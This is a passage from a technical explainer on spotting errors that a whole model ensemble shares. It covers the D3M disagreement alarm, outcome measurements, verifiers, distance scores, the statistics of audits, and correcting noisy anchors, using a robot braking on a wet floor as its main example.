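Developers can also limit false alarms through the threshold. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, do this with an alarm called D3M, which judges a batch of inputs at once:

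1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution of outputs for each input, and draw many samples from it.
2. For each sample, count how often its labels differ from the network's main predictions on a batch of familiar inputs, and keep the highest rate among the samples.
3. Repeat this for many familiar batches, and set the threshold so that only 10% of the highest rates exceed it.
4. Sound the alarm when a new batch exceeds the threshold.

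When the inputs come from the same distribution as before, about 10% of batches cause a false alarm. No step after the initial training needs labels. But the samples differ only in the last layer, so an error in the features below it can still affect all of them.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

The most direct way to expose a shared error is to measure an outcome. The measured stopping distance on the wet floor is 5.44 m, which is 3.40 m from the mean prediction, while disagreement among the models is still 0.07 m. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gap is 17 standard deviations, far too large for noise to explain. The engineers must estimate this noise separately, for example by measuring a known distance many times, because estimating it from the models' errors on the wet floor would count the shared error as noise.

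Measuring the stop does not help if the robot has already hit a shelf, so the robot could brake once in an empty aisle first. From 2 m/s it needs 0.51 m to stop on the dry floor and 1.36 m on the wet one, a difference of about four standard deviations of the noise. From 1 m/s the distances are 0.13 m and 0.34 m, a difference of only about one standard deviation, so the engineers would have to average 16 stops to get equally strong evidence. In other fields there may be no quick test. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues monitor predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so confirming that a patient survived takes two weeks.

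An exact verifier can check some outputs before anyone uses them. If five models agree that 91 = 7 × 12, multiplying 7 by 12 shows that they are all wrong. But a verifier detects only violations of the property it tests. If it checks that a program's output is in alphabetical order, it will accept an empty list even when the program should have sorted a hundred names. A verifier also can't help choose among answers that all fail. Afrin and Shihab had this problem with a set of programming tasks, because the small language model they used didn't solve any of them.

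A third kind of evidence is an input's distance from the training data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, compares a network's features for an input with its features for the training data. It takes little compute and can be calculated before any outcome is known, but a large distance shows only that the input is unfamiliar, not that the prediction is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two disagreement alarms on three changes in the data that made a classifier less accurate. The table shows how often each alarm detected the change from 50 unlabelled inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

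| Alarm | Heart patients at other hospitals | New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue slides from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10.1 closely resembles CIFAR-10, and the distance score raised an alarm no more often than it would have for unchanged data. Disagreement detected the change in most runs. All three alarms usually worked on the slides, where staining and imaging differ between hospitals. D3M's result for the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

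Distance can also reveal an unfamiliar input on which the members agree. It would not detect the wet floor if speed were the only input. Adding a camera image as an input might make it stop the robot for harmless varnish. Its value also depends on the model. Combining a distance score with disagreement slightly improved the ranking of errors for one kind of world model and slightly worsened it for two others.

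| Anchor | What it detects | Main cost | Does it work before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Errors that are large compared with the measurement noise | A trial, or a wait for the result | Only if the trial is safe |
| Exact verifier | Violations of the property it tests | Defining the property and running the test | Yes, if it runs before anyone uses the output |
| Labelled audit of unanimous cases | The error rate among such cases | An expert's time for each case | Yes, if it comes before deployment, but it doesn't warn about individual cases |
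| Distance from the training data | Unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the prediction is wrong | Little computation | Yes |

### Auditing unanimous answers

If a system already sends disagreements to an expert, the errors that remain are in the unanimous answers. An audit estimates how common they are by checking a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of all unanimous answers are wrong, the chance of finding no error in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

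$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

If 300 randomly chosen unanimous answers are all correct, the error rate among unanimous answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked answers, all correct. If one of $n$ checked answers is wrong, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

A small audit can reveal a large problem. When the bearing classifiers ran at an unfamiliar speed, 28.7% of their unanimous diagnoses were wrong. Checking ten randomly chosen unanimous diagnoses would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

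The limit holds only for the distribution that the sample came from. Suppose 0.1% of the robot's stops are on wet floors. An audit of 300 random stops has a 74% chance of including no wet floors. If a pipe then bursts and 20% of stops are on wet floors, the audit's limit of 1% no longer applies. The engineers could check 300 stops on each kind of floor instead, but only if they know that the kind of floor matters.

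Selecting outputs for a high score also changes their distribution. If all the reward models overrate one answer in 1,000, an audit of 300 random answers will probably miss the error, but a search for the highest score among 1,000 answers will probably select an overrated one. An audit of a system that selects answers this way has to sample the selected answers.

The calculation also assumes that the expert recognizes every error. If the expert misses a fraction $m$ of them, the limit becomes

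$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

With $m=0.5$, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the expert makes the same mistake as the models, $m$ is 1 for that mistake, and no number of checks will reveal it.

### Anchors with errors of their own

An imperfect anchor can make the shared error look larger or smaller than it is. Let $e$ be the error of an ensemble's average score, apart from any constant offset, and $\eta$ the anchor's error. Comparing the score with the anchor gives $e-\eta$ instead of $e$. If the two errors are independent and the anchor's has variance $\tau^2$, then

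$$\operatorname{Var}(e-\eta)=\operatorname{Var}(e)+\tau^2$$

The extra $\tau^2$ looks like shared error, but disagreement doesn't change, because it doesn't involve the anchor.

Afrin and Shihab remove this extra variance with a second anchor. They compare the ensemble with each anchor separately and calculate the covariance of the two measured errors:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e-\eta_1,e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(e)-\operatorname{Cov}(e,\eta_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(e,\eta_2)+\operatorname{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2)$$

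If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving only $\operatorname{Var}(e)$. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of it at every noise level, while a single anchor overestimated it by about $\tau^2$.

The result depends on that independence. If four evaluators share an error with a variance of 0.5, and each also has its own error with a variance of 0.5, the error of their average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The table shows what one and two anchors would measure.

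| Errors in each anchor | One anchor | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with variance 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| An error that both anchors share (variance 0.3) and independent noise (0.2) | 1.125 | 0.925 |
| The evaluators' own shared error and independent noise with variance 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

In the last row, the two-anchor method hides the shared error completely, leaving only the 0.125 from member-specific errors. The single anchor gives the right total only because its noise happens to be as large as the error it hides.

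Scores alone cannot show whether the anchors are independent, for the same reason that the evaluators' scores cannot reveal a shared error. Any argument that the anchors are independent has to rest on how they work. Afrin and Shihab consider an exact verifier and a separate judge more credible than two closely related language models. For the robot, a tape measure and a laser would be better than two lasers with the same calibration fault.

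Real anchors can also disagree badly. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensemble. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. For the mathematics problems, the known answers are an error-free anchor if quality means only a correct final answer. Afrin and Shihab therefore regard the two-anchor method as validated only in simulation.

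### Setting the alarms separately

Disagreement and anchors detect different errors, so each needs its own alarm and threshold. The engineers can set the disagreement threshold from the members' spread on familiar inputs, and the outcome threshold from the measurement noise, for example at four standard deviations. Either alarm should be enough to stop the robot. If each gives a false alarm on at most 1% of stops, there will be a false alarm from at least one of them on at most 2%.

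Requiring both alarms to go off would miss the error on the wet floor, where the measured stop is 17 standard deviations from the mean prediction but the members agree. Measuring a stop only after the members disagree would be just as bad, because the robot would never measure the stops that could reveal their shared error. The disagreement alarm is still useful because, at an untested speed, the members may differ by more than 0.3 m before the robot has made a single stop.

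The same applies to experts' time. An engineer who can check 100 stops a week could check the 70 with the most disagreement and 30 chosen at random from those where the members agreed. If conditions stay the same and the random checks find no errors for ten weeks, the error rate among stops where the members agree is below about 1% with 95% confidence.
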